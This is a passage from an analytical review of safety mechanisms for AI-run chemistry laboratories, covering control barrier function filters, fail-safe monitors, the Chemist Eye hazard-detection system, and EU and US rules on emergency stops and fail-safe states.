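The Toronto agent only measured samples whose reactions had finished, so it could nearly always stop safely. A controller that heats and mixes reactions in progress must keep each one within safe limits and have a response ready for when it can no longer confirm that it is doing so. *Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, proposes ways to enforce the limits. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up, adds the automatic response. Both papers mostly describe designs. Chemist Eye, a system from the University of Liverpool, uses an AI model for part of its response, and its developers have tested it on recordings from a working laboratory.

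### The permitted operating region

A language model can write a correctly formatted command that would be dangerous to carry out. *Safe-SDL* calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". It proposes defining in advance the conditions in which the laboratory may operate, and refusing any command that leads outside them. The idea comes from self-driving vehicles, whose makers specify the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) had already compared the safety of self-driving laboratories and vehicles.

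In mathematical terms, the state x lists everything relevant to safety, such as temperatures, pressures, robot positions and the contents of each vessel. Each limit becomes a function cᵢ(x) that is zero or negative when the laboratory respects the limit. The permitted region C contains the states that respect every limit at once:

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

For a vessel that must not exceed 100 °C, the function is T − 100, where T is the temperature in °C. It equals −10 at 90 °C, which is allowed, and +5 at 105 °C, which exceeds the limit. For a robot that must stay at least 5 cm from a flask, the function is 5 minus the distance in centimetres. If any function is positive, the laboratory is outside the safe region, however large the other margins are.

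Chemical compatibility fits this scheme less well. Two chemicals either share a vessel or they don't, so there is no rising measurement to warn of danger. The laboratory has to check for forbidden combinations before each transfer.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) adopts these operating regions for a system called VERID. VERID's simulator checks vessel volumes, clearances, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility before execution. The adoption suggests that other engineers find the idea usable, but not that it prevents accidents.

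### Correcting a command as little as possible

A vessel can keep warming after its heater turns off, so it may be too late to act when the temperature reaches the limit. *Safe-SDL* therefore uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. The closer the laboratory is to a limit, the more slowly it may approach it. In the simplest version, the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

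The constant γ sets how fast the margin may shrink. Suppose the limit is 100 °C, the mixture is at 90 °C and γ is 0.1 per second. The margin is 10 °C, so it may shrink by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 °C per second. The mixture may therefore heat up by no more than 1 °C per second, and the permitted rate falls as it gets hotter:

| Temperature | Margin | Fastest permitted heating |
|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 10 °C | 1 °C per second |
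| 95 °C | 5 °C | 0.5 °C per second |
| 99 °C | 1 °C | 0.1 °C per second |
| 100 °C | 0 °C | None |

If the AI asks for 3 °C per second at 90 °C, the filter reduces this to 1 °C per second. A request for 0.4 °C per second passes unchanged, as does any request to cool. In general, the filter picks the command u that is closest to the AI's command among those that satisfy the rule for every limit:

u* = argmin ‖u − u_AI‖²

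A mixture that heated as fast as the rule allowed would reach 96.3 °C after 10 seconds and 99.5 °C after 30, but never 100 °C. The AI keeps full control of the experiment except near a limit, so the filter should ruin fewer experiments than a simple cut-out.

The guarantee holds only if the equipment can do what the filter requires. Suppose the reaction alone warms the mixture by 3 °C per second, and full cooling can offset only half of that. At 90 °C, the mixture would still warm by 1.5 °C per second with the heater off and cooling at full power, so no available command would satisfy the rule. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the paper behind the method, covers both such equipment limits and quantities that a command affects only indirectly. For example, a heater may warm a jacket around the vessel, which then warms the mixture. If the jacket is at 130 °C, the mixture keeps heating after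 the heater is turned off, so the filter has to limit the jacket's temperature as well.

The filter also has to run often. If a command to heat by 1 °C per second stays in force without a new check, the mixture in the example reaches 100 °C after 10 seconds and 105 °C after 15. An AI planner that issues an instruction every few minutes would be too slow to act as the filter. *Safe-SDL* puts the filter on dedicated hardware, separate from the planning software.

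### From request to confirmation

Many laboratory commands are single actions, such as adding 5 ml of a reagent. *Safe-SDL* handles them like database transactions, which either finish completely or leave no trace:

1. **Request:** the AI states the change it wants, and the system logs its reasons.
2. **Lock:** the system reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Simulate:** a digital twin, which is a software model that sensor data keep up to date, predicts everything that will happen on the way to the new state.
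4. **Test:** the system compares that prediction with the limits.
5. **Execute:** the equipment acts only if the test succeeds, and it aborts if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. **Confirm:** the system checks the result against the request and releases the equipment.

A failed test or a fault during execution leads to an abort step, which logs the event and undoes what it can.

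Locking matters even when nothing is dangerous. One of the platforms that Möller and colleagues connected to their AI agent returns measurements without showing which request they belong to. The agent therefore runs one experiment at a time to avoid assigning a result to the wrong mixture. However, a lock must never delay a safe response, which may need the same pump or valve immediately.

The Toronto software checked whether the agent had permission for each measurement. Safe-SDL's simulation step is also meant to predict what the chemicals will do, which is much harder but much more useful in a laboratory that runs reactions.

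### The catalyst case

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the sequence with a reaction that needs a catalyst, a substance that speeds it up. The AI planner issues a command to inject all the catalyst at once to finish the reaction quickly. The simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor's cooling can handle. The system rejects the command and suggests adding the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes dripping it in over 30 minutes. This plan passes the test, and the reaction stays within its limits.

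The paper calls this a documented intervention and links it to UniLabOS, a Chinese software platform for automated laboratories. But it gives no date, site, reaction or measured data, and most of the account is in a figure caption. *UniLabOS* (2025), the platform's own paper, does not include the intervention among its four case studies. The simulations described there check for collisions and track liquid volumes, but the paper does not mention predicting the heat of a reaction, which the catalyst case would require.

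*Safe-SDL* uses the abbreviation CRUTD for create, read, undergo, test and do, while *UniLabOS* uses it for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations for keeping track of materials.

The Safe-SDL team thanks the developers of UniLabOS, so it may have heard about the case directly from them. But the paper leaves "empirical deployment results" to future versions. Until somebody publishes the data, the case is best treated as an illustration of how the system should work.

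### A monitor that starts the safe response

The February design mainly checks the AI's proposed actions. If a temperature sensor froze at 90 °C, the filter alone would allow 1 °C of heating per second indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues add a monitor that treats missing information as a danger. It blocks pending actions and starts a preset safe response if safety data are invalid or out of date, a heartbeat signal stops, or the safety margin becomes too small.

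To compare different kinds of margin, the monitor divides each by a fixed scale and uses the smallest result:

m = min{(T_crit − T)/s_T, (F_max − F)/s_F, (d − d_safe)/s_d}

Here T is the temperature, F is the robot's contact force, d is its distance from glassware it must not touch, and the s terms are the scales. Suppose the mixture is at 90 °C, with a limit of 100 °C and a scale of 20 °C, which gives a margin of 0.5. The robot presses with 12 newtons, with a limit of 20 and a scale of 20, which gives 0.4. It is 8 cm from a flask, with a minimum of 5 cm and a scale of 10 cm, which gives 0.3. The overall margin is the smallest of these, 0.3. If the threshold is 0.2, the run continues until the temperature rises above 96 °C, the force rises above 16 newtons or the distance falls below 7 cm.

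The published loop works as follows:

1. The software gathers the latest images, robot positions and measurements.
2. The monitor checks that the data are valid and calculates the margin.
3. If either check fails, or the run has used up its time or retries, the software blocks pending actions and starts the safe response. It attempts a recovery if the equipment supports one, logs the decision and ends the run.
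4. Otherwise, the AI proposes robot movements and instrument commands.
5. A gate checks their format, safety and equipment needs.
6. The equipment acts only if the proposal passes and the software has saved a record of it. If not, the software does nothing or asks a person to review the proposal.
7. The software records the results and starts again.

Step 6 has a sensible default, because a full disk or broken log prevents new actions instead of letting them go unrecorded.

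Zhang and colleagues say that monitoring must run independently of the AI, including during long waits. But the loop as written runs the monitor and the AI one after the other, so if the AI froze at step 4, the next check would never happen. A laboratory would need to run the monitor as a separate program, preferably on a separate computer.

The loop also ends the run even after a successful recovery. With a check every five seconds, a 12-hour run has 8,640 checks. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the laboratory loses about one run in 12. If the reaction can safely wait, the laboratory could reduce these losses by pausing briefly to see whether the data return.

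### Steps that cannot be undone

When a transfer fails in *UniLabOS*, the system restores the old values in the digital record and raises an error, but this can't unmix liquids that have already been combined. If a pump fails after moving 3 ml out of 10, the restored record shows 10 ml in the first bottle when it actually holds 7, so somebody has to measure what is there before the next step.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing steps that a later action can offset from those that it can't. For example, cooling may offset heating. The developers of a device's software must mark irreversible operations as "non-compensable". The system can then require a higher level of approval for these operations or forbid automatic retries.

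Each command also carries a unique label, so a retry after a lost confirmation does not add the same liquid twice. The label is less helpful if the power fails while the device is adding liquid, because the device may have no record of how much it added.

The proposal attaches the mark to a device's operations, but whether a step is reversible also depends on the material. Heating water to 80 °C and cooling it again is reversible, while the same treatment would ruin most proteins. The mark should therefore depend on both the operation and the material.

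A controller could also use such marks to decide where to pause. Before an irreversible step, it could check that its supervisors were reachable and that it had enough cooling, reagents and backup power to reach the next safe state without their help, and wait if either check failed.

### Time from failure to a safe state

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how often a laboratory breaks its limits, how many hazardous actions it intercepts, how often it blocks normal ones, and the "time from failure to a safe state". They want engineers to cause faults deliberately in controlled conditions, because a laboratory without accidents may never have had a serious fault.

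The last measure is especially useful because it includes the physical process as well as the software. Suppose a temperature sensor freezes. The monitor takes ten seconds to detect the fault and one second to turn off the heater, and the mixture then cools from 95 °C to a safe 60 °C at 2 °C per minute. The whole response takes almost 18 minutes, but the software takes only 11 seconds of that. A smaller batch or stronger cooling would therefore shorten the response much more than faster software would. The laboratory would also need a second thermometer to determine when the mixture had reached 60 °C.

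An average response time could hide the slowest responses, which matter most. If 99 responses take five minutes and one takes two hours, the average is just over six minutes. Zhang and colleagues ask for worst-case figures as well. The laboratory should compare these with the time each process takes to become dangerous.

### What the team has built

| Part of the October design | Status |
|---|---|
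| Control engine, device connections, and log of commands and events | Built, but the team has not yet validated a full replay of an experiment |
| Monitor, gate and automatic safe response | Proposed |
| Device descriptions that mark irreversible steps | Proposed |
| AI policy that controls robots and instruments | Designed but not trained |
| Tests with deliberate faults | Planned, with no full results yet |
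| Safety statistics from real equipment | None yet |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this status and call the benefits hypotheses to test. No one has measured how long any laboratory using their design takes to reach a safe state after a failure.

*UniLabOS* reports a test on real equipment in which its developers disconnected a station that assembled battery cells. The central scheduler detected the missing heartbeat and paused the tasks that depended on that station, while another station went on mixing electrolytes. After reconnection, the two sides compared their records. Pausing only the dependent tasks was sensible because the fault affected only part of the laboratory.

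However, a UniLabOS site that loses its outside connection can also keep working through its own queue. This protects an experiment from a brief network failure, but as with the Toronto instrument, a full queue could keep the equipment running for hours after the supervisors could no longer stop it. The queue should therefore contain only steps that are safe to finish unsupervised.

### Hazards that the checks leave out

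A mathematical guarantee covers only the hazards that somebody has included. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this limit in simulation by turning written laboratory rules into automatic checks and trying them on 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. When the rules were translated perfectly, the checks caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios and wrongly flagged four of the safe ones. The 16 unsafe scenarios they missed needed kinds of check that did not exist yet, such as tracking the heat from a reaction, which the catalyst case depends on.

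When a trained language model translated the rules, the checks caught only 41 unsafe scenarios. The translation therefore accounted for 13 of the 29 misses, and the missing kinds of check for the other 16. A better language model could fix the first 13, but engineers would have to build new checks to catch the rest.

The checks also depend on accurate sensors. If the thermometer in the earlier example reads 3 °C too low, the filter keeps the reading below 100 °C while the real temperature approaches 103 °C. If the engineers knew the size of the error, they could solve this by setting the limit at 97 °C. An independent second sensor could reveal an error larger than 3 °C.

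A sensor can also miss a problem while working correctly. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system moved on to later steps with the wrong material. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their monitor does not cover unknown reactions or complete sensor failures. They say such cases need safe termination, so the laboratory must have a response that works even when the controller cannot identify the problem.

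### Choosing the response for each process

The monitor can determine when to start the safe response, but chemists and engineers still have to decide what that response should be. In *LabEvolver* (2026), software checks that each action is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. If any check fails, the default is to halt physical execution immediately. This works well in the paper's example, where an arm still holding a test tube tries to pick up a pH meter. It would be a poor default for a hot reaction if halting also stopped the stirrer and the cooling pump.

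*UniLabOS* describes a better model, a water-splitting electrolyser whose designers chose a response that suited the process and did not require a full stop. When dissolved material in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, the controller switched the electrolyser from a constant current of 1.5 amps to a constant 1.82 volts. The current fell to about 0.69 amps, which protected the catalyst, while the water flow increased to improve the water quality. The equipment returned to normal operation when the water quality recovered.

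The catalyst case shows why the response may also have to change during a run. Dripping in the catalyst keeps the reaction slow, but a catalyst is not used up, so a small amount can keep the whole mixture reacting. Stopping the drip therefore does not stop the heat:

| When the controller loses contact | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Before any catalyst goes in | Turn off the heater and do not add catalyst |
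| Halfway through the addition | Stop adding catalyst, and keep stirring and cooling |
| After the addition | Keep stirring and cooling until the reaction finishes |

If the chemistry allowed it, the laboratory could instead drip in an ingredient that the reaction uses up. The safe response would then be much simpler, because stopping the drip would stop the reaction once that ingredient ran out.

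Zhang and colleagues give the example of a heater that accepts settings from 4 to 150 °C and returns to a preset safe temperature after a fault. That range doesn't account for the mixture being heated, so if the mixture decomposes at 120 °C, somebody has to enter a lower maximum and a suitable safe temperature for that experiment.

### How Chemist Eye watches a laboratory

Safe-SDL keeps the AI out of the decision to start a safe response, whereas *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI model part of that decision. The Chemist Eye system monitors a Liverpool laboratory where three mobile robots move between instruments. Ordinary fire alarms do not control the robots, whose lithium batteries could make a nearby fire worse.

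Chemist Eye uses a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, to check whether people are wearing lab coats and whether somebody may have collapsed. It detects fires with infrared cameras instead of the model. The cameras point at places such as hotplates and raise an alarm when the temperature passes a threshold, which was 55 °C in the tests. After a suspected fire or accident, the system alerts staff through Slack, shows the model a map and prompts it to choose where the robots should go.

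The response to a missing lab coat is simpler. The system freezes the robots and plays spoken warnings, and it alerts staff if the person still has no coat on after ten minutes. These steps follow ordinary programmed rules, and they worked every time once the model had detected the missing coat.

Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested Chemist Eye by replaying recordings from the laboratory, with volunteers kneeling or crawling to simulate an accident. They were right not to light fires or ask people to pretend to collapse near moving robots, but as a result nobody knows how the complete system performs in an emergency.

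### How well it recognised people in trouble

In the first tests, the best combination of model and questions identified lab coats correctly in 97.5% of images and posture in 97%. The wording of the questions made a large difference. When the researchers asked LLaVA-Phi3, the better of two small models, a yes-or-no question that listed six postures, it was right only half the time, and 93% of its answers were not in the requested format. The 97% result for posture came from asking three questions and searching the answers for keywords. The researchers chose those keywords after studying the models' answers, so this figure may be too high.

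They then tried 900 harder images, in which several people might be present and objects hid parts of their bodies. For comparison, they included YOLOv8-pose, a conventional vision program that locates parts of the body.

| Method | Recognised people lying down | Recognised people not lying down | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 98% | 75% | 18 s |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 97% | 83% | 12 s |
| YOLOv8-pose | 63% | 98% | 0.009 s |

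Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues reported an overall hazard detection rate of about 97% in their 2025 preprint and 88% in the final paper. The lower figure matches the average of the best posture and lab-coat results on the harder images, and is a better guide to performance in a busy laboratory.

The language models rarely missed a person on the floor, but they raised many false alarms. If LLaVA-Phi3 checked one standing person every minute and raised a false alarm on 17% of the images, staff would get about ten an hour and soon ignore them. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but less than multiplying the error rates would suggest, because whatever confuses the model in one image may still be there in the next.

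### Where the robots should go

The researchers also asked the models to choose safe positions for the three robots. An answer failed if it made the robots block each other, used a position that did not exist, or put a robot too close to the danger. The table combines the results from two styles of map.

| What the model received | LLaVA-7B, accident | LLaVA-Phi3, accident | LLaVA-7B, fire | LLaVA-Phi3, fire |
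|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Map and a list of safe positions | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The models succeeded in 30 of 80 trials when given only a map. Giving them every valid position, including dangerous ones, did not help with fires, where they succeeded in 11 of 40 trials.

Chemist Eye's headline figure of 95% for decisions applies only when the model chooses from a list of positions that the system has already judged safe by drawing safety zones around people and hazards. Even with the list, LLaVA-Phi3 failed in most of the accident trials. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini succeeded in 38 of 40 trials with the list, but it needs an internet connection, which may fail in the same emergency. The samples are also small, so a model that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials could have a true failure rate as high as one in four.

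### Should a learned model have this job?

The main argument for the model is that it can recognise situations that are hard to describe in a rule, such as a chemist collapsing. A thermometer cannot detect this, and YOLOv8-pose missed more than a third of the people lying down, partly because objects hid their bodies. The model also needed no special training, so a laboratory does not have to collect thousands of pictures of its staff. It could be most valuable at night, when a person working alone has no colleague to call for help.

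Munguia-Galeano and colleagues also argue that the model can adapt to a new floor plan if given an updated map. That is true in principle, but the model performs poorly with only a map. The researchers conclude that such models are "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions", though promising for alerting people.

*From Sensing to Reasoning* compared models as assistants in automated laboratories and found none with an overall accuracy above 80% when they had to follow protocols and safety rules. Newer models would probably do better than those in either study, so these percentages should not settle the question. But a more accurate model may still be slow, depend on a network or give a different answer when somebody rewords the prompt.

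A fast response matters most in a fire, because burning solvent can spread within seconds. The infrared camera reports a high temperature in about 0.3 seconds, but the robots may still not be able to move away in time. A local rule could immediately stop them from driving towards the heat while slower software determines whether they should go somewhere else.

The best use of the model is therefore to raise alarms that other sensors would miss. Like the laboratory's controller, it could trigger a stop but should not be able to cancel or reset one. Ordinary software could choose where the robots go, since the system already calculates which positions are safe. It could send each robot to the nearest free position that it can reach without passing the hazard, and would never send a robot to a nonexistent position or two robots to the same one. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues did not compare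 their models with such a rule. Running the rule on the same maps would show whether the model improves this part of the response.

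## Legal duties to provide a stop and a safe state

European Union law already requires most machines to have an emergency stop. From 20 January 2027, it will also require them to stay safe when they lose a network connection. But it has no clear rule for a fixed laboratory robot that is still connected while its supervisor is asleep.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and the EU Machinery Regulation covers powered machines with moving parts. The AI Act comes closer to describing a fail-safe default, but the Machinery Regulation will apply to far more laboratories.

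### The stop button in the AI Act

Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act apply only to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". A button that cut a reactor's cooling along with its heater would probably not comply. But Article 14 only requires that a person be able to stop the system, which does not help when nobody is there to press the button.

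Article 15 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024; unofficial copy from AGORA) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one optional way to achieve this. The act's preamble describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its own operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves preset limits. This is close to what an unattended laboratory needs, since a missing heartbeat signal could be one of those anomalies. However, the preamble only guides interpretation of the act and creates no duties of its own.

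Neither article applies yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Why few laboratory controllers are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Laboratory research is not among them. The employment category includes some systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A camera system like Chemist Eye, which checks whether staff are wearing lab coats,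 might therefore be high-risk while the AI heating a nearby reactor is not.

The product route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Under the Omnibus, a safety component is one meant to reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for optimisation, automation or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition would therefore exclude GPT-5's choice of cell-free recipes at Ginkgo, but it might include a controller that heats flammable solvent.

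A laboratory with an independent heater cut-out could argue that a failure of its controller no longer endangers anyone. Accepting that argument would be sensible, because it would reward laboratories for keeping the stop separate from the AI, but only if someone regularly tests the cut-out. Dividing the controller into several agents, as AutoDNA does, would not avoid high-risk classification. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also cover linked AI agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

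Under the Omnibus, Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts could cover a supervisor's absence, but the Omnibus only requires the Commission to reflect the AI Act's requirements, which assume that someone is there to press a stop button.

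The AI Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The preamble, as AI Act Explorer reproduces it, keeps any other AI system used in research within the act. An agent that a chemistry group writes to run its own reactor would be excluded, while GPT-5 would not, because OpenAI built it for many purposes. The exclusion makes little practical difference to whether the act requires a stop button, because Articles 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems.

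### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements apply to machine control systems whether or not they use AI. A hardware fault or control logic error must not create a hazardous situation, and the control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. A machine that learns must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operators may change its safety settings in a way that could be dangerous.

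The rules on emergency stops largely match those in ISO 13850. If several machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. This partly addresses the risk that a stop halts the AI agent but leaves the centrifuge running.

Section 1.2.6 of the regulation's third annex comes closest to a fail-safe default. It requires that the loss or return of power, or of a network connection, not lead to a hazardous situation. If the network fails while a robot arm is holding an open flask above a hotplate, the arm must not drop the flask, the hotplate must not reach a dangerous temperature, and the arm must not start unexpectedly when the connection returns. The old directive had a similar rule for power failures, which the 2023 regulation extends to network failures.

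The regulation is stricter for mobile machines. An autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and accepts a few commands, such as stop. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. Remote-controlled mobile machines must also stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a set time, which amounts to a legal requirement for a heartbeat and a watchdog timer.

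These rules would cover robots that drive between instruments in an EU laboratory, like the three in Liverpool, but not an arm bolted to a bench. The regulation defines the supervisory function as a device and does not require the supervisor to respond, so the function can be active while the supervisor is asleep. The Waterfall crash exposed the same weakness in the dead-man pedal.

Under this wording, the supervisor may use the remote commands, including stop, only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this would prevent a supervisor who relies on cameras from stopping the machine remotely if the video feed fails, so the machine would need to stop by itself.

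| Event | What the regulation requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power or network fails | No hazardous situation | How many hours the laboratory must stay safe |
| Supervisor stops responding | For autonomous mobile machines, an active supervisory function; nothing specific for fixed ones | How to tell whether anyone is paying attention |
| A protective device fails | It stays fully effective or gives a stop command | What to do if stopping is itself dangerous |
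| The machine gives off a hazardous substance | Equipment to contain, capture or treat it | What happens to the building's airflow and drains |

Separate EU directives on biological agents at work and on genetically modified microorganisms cover the containment of germs.

The Commission's guide to the new regulation may fill some of these gaps, although it will not be legally binding. A news page from the software company IBF Solutions, *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, reported in November 2026 that four chapters of the guide had appeared, including one on cybersecurity and control systems. The chapter on AI-based safety functions still lacked full approval, and the one on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished.

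### A university's own system

Suppose a university chemistry group connects a robot arm, a heated reactor and a pump, and writes an AI agent to run them overnight. The AI Act excludes the agent if its only purpose is research. The Machinery Regulation has a narrower exclusion, for machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories".

The 2006 directive has the same exclusion. According to the European Commission's guide to that directive, applying the full requirements to equipment built for one particular project would be unreasonable. The exclusion therefore covers only equipment that will go out of use when its projects end, not permanently installed machines for general research. The regulation applies if the group plans to use the system for one project after another, as many self-driving laboratories do, but not if the group builds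 it for a three-year project and then dismantles it.

A university that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer. It has to assess the risks of the whole system, even if the suppliers had already certified every part. Many research groups may not realise this.

If the exclusion does apply, the AI Act does not fill the gap, because, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains, it does not extend other product laws to products they leave out. EU law on work equipment still requires employers to provide a control that stops a machine completely and safely, but has no specific rule for when a supervisor is absent. The least regulated machines are therefore temporary, improvised ones, which have probably been tested the least.

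If the group adds an AI agent to a robot that it installed years ago, the new regulation treats this as a substantial modification only if the change meets two conditions. It must create a new hazard or increase an existing one. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. An agent that chooses more dangerous reactions on the same equipment might not meet these conditions, even though it could greatly increase the risk.

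### A commercial cloud laboratory

Suppose a company in the EU links 50 instruments with robot arms and a track, and sells runs to customers over the internet. The machines are permanent and serve many projects, so the Machinery Regulation applies to new installations from January 2027. The supplier is the manufacturer if the company buys a complete system, but the company becomes the manufacturer if it connects the instruments itself so that they work as a single unit.

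The manufacturer, not the customer, therefore has the duty to keep the equipment safe when a connection drops. This is right because a customer, or a customer's AI agent, cannot control a machine it has lost contact with.

The company would find it harder to rely on the AI Act's research exclusion if some customers order routine quality tests, because its controller would no longer serve research alone. But the controller would still be high-risk only if it were a safety component in machinery that needs an outside assessment.

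| | University system for one project | Permanent university system | Commercial cloud laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's research exclusion | Covers an agent built only for research | Covers an agent built only for research | Doubtful if customers order routine tests |
| Machinery Regulation | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Duty to stay safe if the network fails | No specific duty | Yes | Yes |
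| Duty if the supervisor does not respond (fixed machines) | None specific | None specific | None specific |

### Rules in the United States

American law relies on general duties. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously injure employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty, along with rules on machine guards and on locking off power during repairs. These rules protect workers, so they apply most clearly when somebody has to enter a robot's enclosure and less clearly to an experiment running in an empty room. Federal OSHA does not cover state university employees, but states with their own approved programmes must cover them.

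OSHA's laboratory standard requires a written plan for work with hazardous chemicals, and the plan must state which operations need the employer's approval in advance. A laboratory could list unattended AI-directed runs among them, but the standard does not require this.

OSHA's rules for chemical plants require written emergency shutdown procedures, but they apply only above threshold quantities of listed chemicals, which few laboratories hold. The rules also assign responsibility for the shutdown to qualified operators, and so assume that an operator is available.

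American biosafety rules depend on what a laboratory works with and who funds it. Laboratories that hold listed germs and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and have an incident response plan that covers power failures and security breaches, including those of information systems. Institutions that receive NIH funding for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must follow the agency's guidelines for that research. The CDC and NIH biosafety manual is advisory unless another rule or a contract makes it binding. A private cloud laboratory that works with unlisted organisms and takes no federal money may therefore have no federal biosafety duties beyond workplace safety law. An executive order of May 2025 called for a strategy to govern dangerous biological research without federal funding, but it focused on the type of research rather than on automation.

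Federal programmes for automated laboratories have mainly tried to build more of them. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended investing in automated cloud laboratories, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced up to $100 million for a network of them. In November 2025, the executive order that created the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, directed the Department of Energy to review its robotic laboratories and the technical and operational standards they need. The review would be a good place to set a standard for when supervision is lost, but the order does not mention one.

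None of these American rules and programmes specifies what an AI controller should do when its supervisors cannot be reached. The incident response plans come closest, but they mainly describe what people should do.

### The case for relying on existing rules

The Machinery Regulation requires a safe result and lets engineers decide how to achieve it. A controller that creates a hazard when its network fails violates it, whether the controller runs on a language model or a simple timer. This approach suits laboratories because the right response varies with the equipment. Requiring every machine to stop as soon as it lost its supervisor would suit a moving robot but not a reactor that needs cooling.

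New rules would also cost money and might overlap with old ones. The European Union gave this as a reason for removing machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Several industry associations wanted more relief. Their *Joint industry position* asked the Commission to delay the machinery rules on cybersecurity until December 2027 and the special assessment of AI safety components until at least two years after the official guidance was ready. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both delays. The Omnibus did not change the January 2027 date.

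The associations have a point about guidance, since a manufacturer cannot easily show that it has met a requirement nobody has explained. But manufacturers have known about the regulation since 2023, and a delay tied to unfinished guidance could last indefinitely.

The AI-run laboratories with the best public records have also done low-hazard work. Introducing detailed rules now might burden university groups whose worst likely accident is a spoiled plate.

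### The case for specific rules

Existing machinery rules work best when the manufacturer knows what the machine will do. Under the regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in how a learning machine behaves. But a self-driving laboratory may choose a reaction that nobody considered in that assessment. Someone then has to work out what the general duty to avoid hazards requires for each new experiment, which may not happen if the law does not specify who must do it.

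The lack of a rule for an unresponsive supervisor is also hard to justify. EU lawmakers thought the problem serious enough to regulate for autonomous warehouse vehicles. A fixed reactor can be more dangerous than a slow-moving robot, and it also runs at night.

Voluntary standards could solve some of this, but a laboratory that pays for backup cooling and night staff has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Legislation would impose the same duty on both.

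A narrow rule covering only hazardous experiments that run unattended seems worthwhile. It would require the operator to write down how long the controller waits for a supervisor, what it does if none responds, and how long the resulting state stays safe. The operator would choose the response, which would avoid the problem of a compulsory stop, but would have to test it before the first run.

In the EU, the delegated acts due by August 2028 could include part of this rule, but only for machinery with high-risk AI. The Commission would therefore need to cover other controllers in its guidance. In the United States, NSF and the Department of Energy could act sooner by making the rule a condition of funding for the cloud laboratories they support.
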